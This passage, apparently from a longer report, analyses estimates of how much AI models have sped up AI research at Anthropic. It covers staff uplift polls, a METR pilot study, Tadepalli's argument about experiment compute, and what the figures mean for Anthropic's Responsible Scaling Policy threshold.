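Cotra finds that the estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to Anthropic staff's average estimate of 12. The staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

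Earlier self-reports also seem to have been too high. When staff reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6, which is 2.5 times lower. Applying the same correction to 12 gives 4.8, which is within Cotra's range for the start of the acceleration but only about half of what Cotra thinks is needed now.

Measured comparisons are rare. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

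The uplift staff reported rose sixfold over a similar period, from 2× with Opus 4.6 to 12× with the best internal model in October. The two comparisons do not quite match, because the internal model may be stronger than Fable 5 and speeding up a script is only one kind of research work. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Still, the pilot gives some reason to doubt that actual uplift rose sixfold.

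### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew as it would have without AI. In a post of 28 November 2026, Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would have bought more, because each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable when researchers produce more ideas.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. Let K be the uplift, and c the amount of experiment compute relative to what the company would have had without AI. Research effort then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × c^0.45. If each unit of research effort is worth V and each unit of compute costs p, the company should keep buying compute until

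0.45 × V × K^0.55 / c^0.55 = p

If V and p are constant, K/c must be constant. A threefold uplift therefore requires three times as much experiment compute. Research effort also triples, since 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that increase comes from AI and 45% from the extra compute.

Tadepalli then applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. The figures appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post.

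| Cause | METR's guess | Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
| AI uplift | 80% | 44% |
| Extra experiment compute | Not separated | 36% |
| Other causes | 20% | 20% |

Interviews with staff give the argument some support. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that they now test many more ideas. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

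The reply also changes Cotra's estimate of uplift. If experiment compute rises in proportion to uplift, research effort does too, and the square in Cotra's calculation disappears. The table starts from different estimates of the total acceleration and attributes 80% of the excess to AI. It ignores rising difficulty and assumes that software used to account for two thirds of progress.

| Total acceleration | Part METR would credit to AI | Speed of software research | Uplift needed, compute on its old path | Uplift needed, compute rises in proportion |
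|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |

If the true uplift had been 12 and compute had responded fully, software research would have gone 12 times as fast, which is far faster than any of METR's analyses suggest. So if Tadepalli is right about compute, the staff's estimate is much too high.

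### How much does the split depend on the cost of compute?

The 55 to 45 split requires a constant marginal cost of compute, meaning each extra unit costs as much as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since the company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less compute and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubles.

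That 80% appears to be a share of the combined gain from uplift and experiment compute. In the formula above, if marginal cost rises 2.5-fold per doubling, compute grows only as K^0.29 and AI's share of that gain is 81%. If other causes account for 20% of the total acceleration, AI would account for about 64% of it.

AI's share of the acceleration is smaller if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas implies. Faster researchers then need extra experiments more, so the company will pay more for them. Tadepalli finds that in this case AI's share stays below 75% even if the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling.

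A labour exponent of 0.9 would bring AI's share of the total acceleration back up to 72%, but Tadepalli considers a split that extreme implausible. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If they pay for each input according to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

The split depends as much on how the value of research grows with its quantity as on the cost of compute. Tadepalli's result holds if twice as much research is worth twice as much to the company. If the value grows only with the square root of the quantity, experiment compute should grow as K^0.35, and AI's share of the joint gain is about 77% even with a constant cost of compute. Competition could have the opposite effect by making a lead over rivals more valuable. Neither how the value of research grows at Anthropic nor the marginal cost of its compute is public, so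 55 to 45 is one of many possible splits.

### Did experiment compute speed up?

Tadepalli's argument concerns what Anthropic should have done. He points out that METR made only two statements about these kinds of compute. First, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not cover experiments. Second, METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can buy more when it needs to.

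Davidson read the evidence differently and wrote that labour growth had accelerated but compute growth had not. Davidson concluded that this ruled out strict bottlenecks, because more labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress without extra compute. If the growth of experiment compute also accelerated, the case is a much weaker test, because two inputs that are both growing faster can speed up research even when neither can replace the other.

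Anthropic had limited room to move compute from customers to research. Less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers, so moving all of that compute to R&D would have raised R&D compute by less than half. Some of the R&D compute went to final training runs and to running AI agents. R&D compute could have reached two or three times its previous trend only if total compute had grown faster.

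Anthropic's compute spending seems to have grown faster than usual in mid-2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If both figures cover the same costs, the annual rate of spending rose about 2.2-fold in four and a half months, compared with 1.7-fold at its usual growth of 4× a year. But this increase came too late to explain why progress sped up in late 2025, and total spending doesn't show how much compute went to experiments.

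Tadepalli considers whether Anthropic was slow to adjust. For AI to be credited with 80% of the joint gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe, because he expects frontier companies to think about compute allocation constantly. But such a company could still be slow to adjust if it had to wait for data centres that it should have ordered a year earlier.

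Yearly figures for experiment compute since 2024 would settle most of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI R&D is done by AI. It gives a snapshot of these for Anthropic, which can't show whether growth in experiment compute has accelerated. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

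### Dividing the credit

Even complete data would not give a single answer. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, and both start at 1. AI then makes researchers four times as fast, and the company responds by buying four times as much experiment compute. Research effort rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3.

| Way of measuring AI's contribution | Research effort | AI's share of the gain |
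|---|---|---|
| Add AI, keep the old compute | 1 → 2 | 33% |
| Divide the growth on a logarithmic scale | Each input doubles effort | 50% |
| Remove AI, keep the extra compute | 4 → 2 | 67% |
| Remove AI and the compute bought because of it | 4 → 1 | 100% |

All four shares describe the same events. When inputs multiply, part of the gain exists only because both increased, and arithmetic alone can't show which input should get credit for it. Adding only AI or only compute produces a third of the gain in each case, which leaves a third unassigned. Removing either one eliminates two thirds of the gain, so shares calculated that way total 133%. Dividing the growth on a logarithmic scale avoids both problems, and Tadepalli uses this method to get 55% and 45%. But it doesn't account for the company having bought the extra compute because of AI.

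This may explain much of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. He suggests that METR credited AI with the effects of the extra experiment compute because that compute was only worth buying once AI had made researchers faster. If so, the two figures could both be right, since METR's 80% is an estimate of how much less acceleration there would have been without AI, while his 44% includes only what AI contributed directly.

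Other causes are just as hard to separate from AI's effect. For example, AI may have helped develop some of the new training methods that sped up progress. If AI revenue pays for hiring, part of the effect of a larger staff is an indirect effect of AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

How much of the acceleration is due to AI matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

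Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

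METR's measured doubling may not meet the first condition, because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that this may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The condition uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20% faster than METR's baseline, progress at twice the baseline would be only 1.67 times that earlier rate.

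The second condition depends on what counts as an effect of AI. Suppose uplift is 2.5 and experiment compute rises 2.5-fold in response, making software research 2.5 times as fast. If software used to account for two thirds of progress, overall progress doubles. If experiment compute had stayed on its old path, uplift would have made overall progress only 1.44 times as fast. The extra compute without uplift would have made it 1.34 times as fast. AI therefore accounts for the whole doubling if its effects include the compute that the company bought because of AI, but falls well short of a doubling if all acceleration in compute is excluded.

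For regulation, the effect of restricting a particular input matters more. Tadepalli thinks his result supports the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on R&D and training compute. In the example, a cap that kept experiment compute on its old path would slow progress from 2 times the old rate to 1.44 times, removing more than half of the acceleration even though AI had set off all of it.
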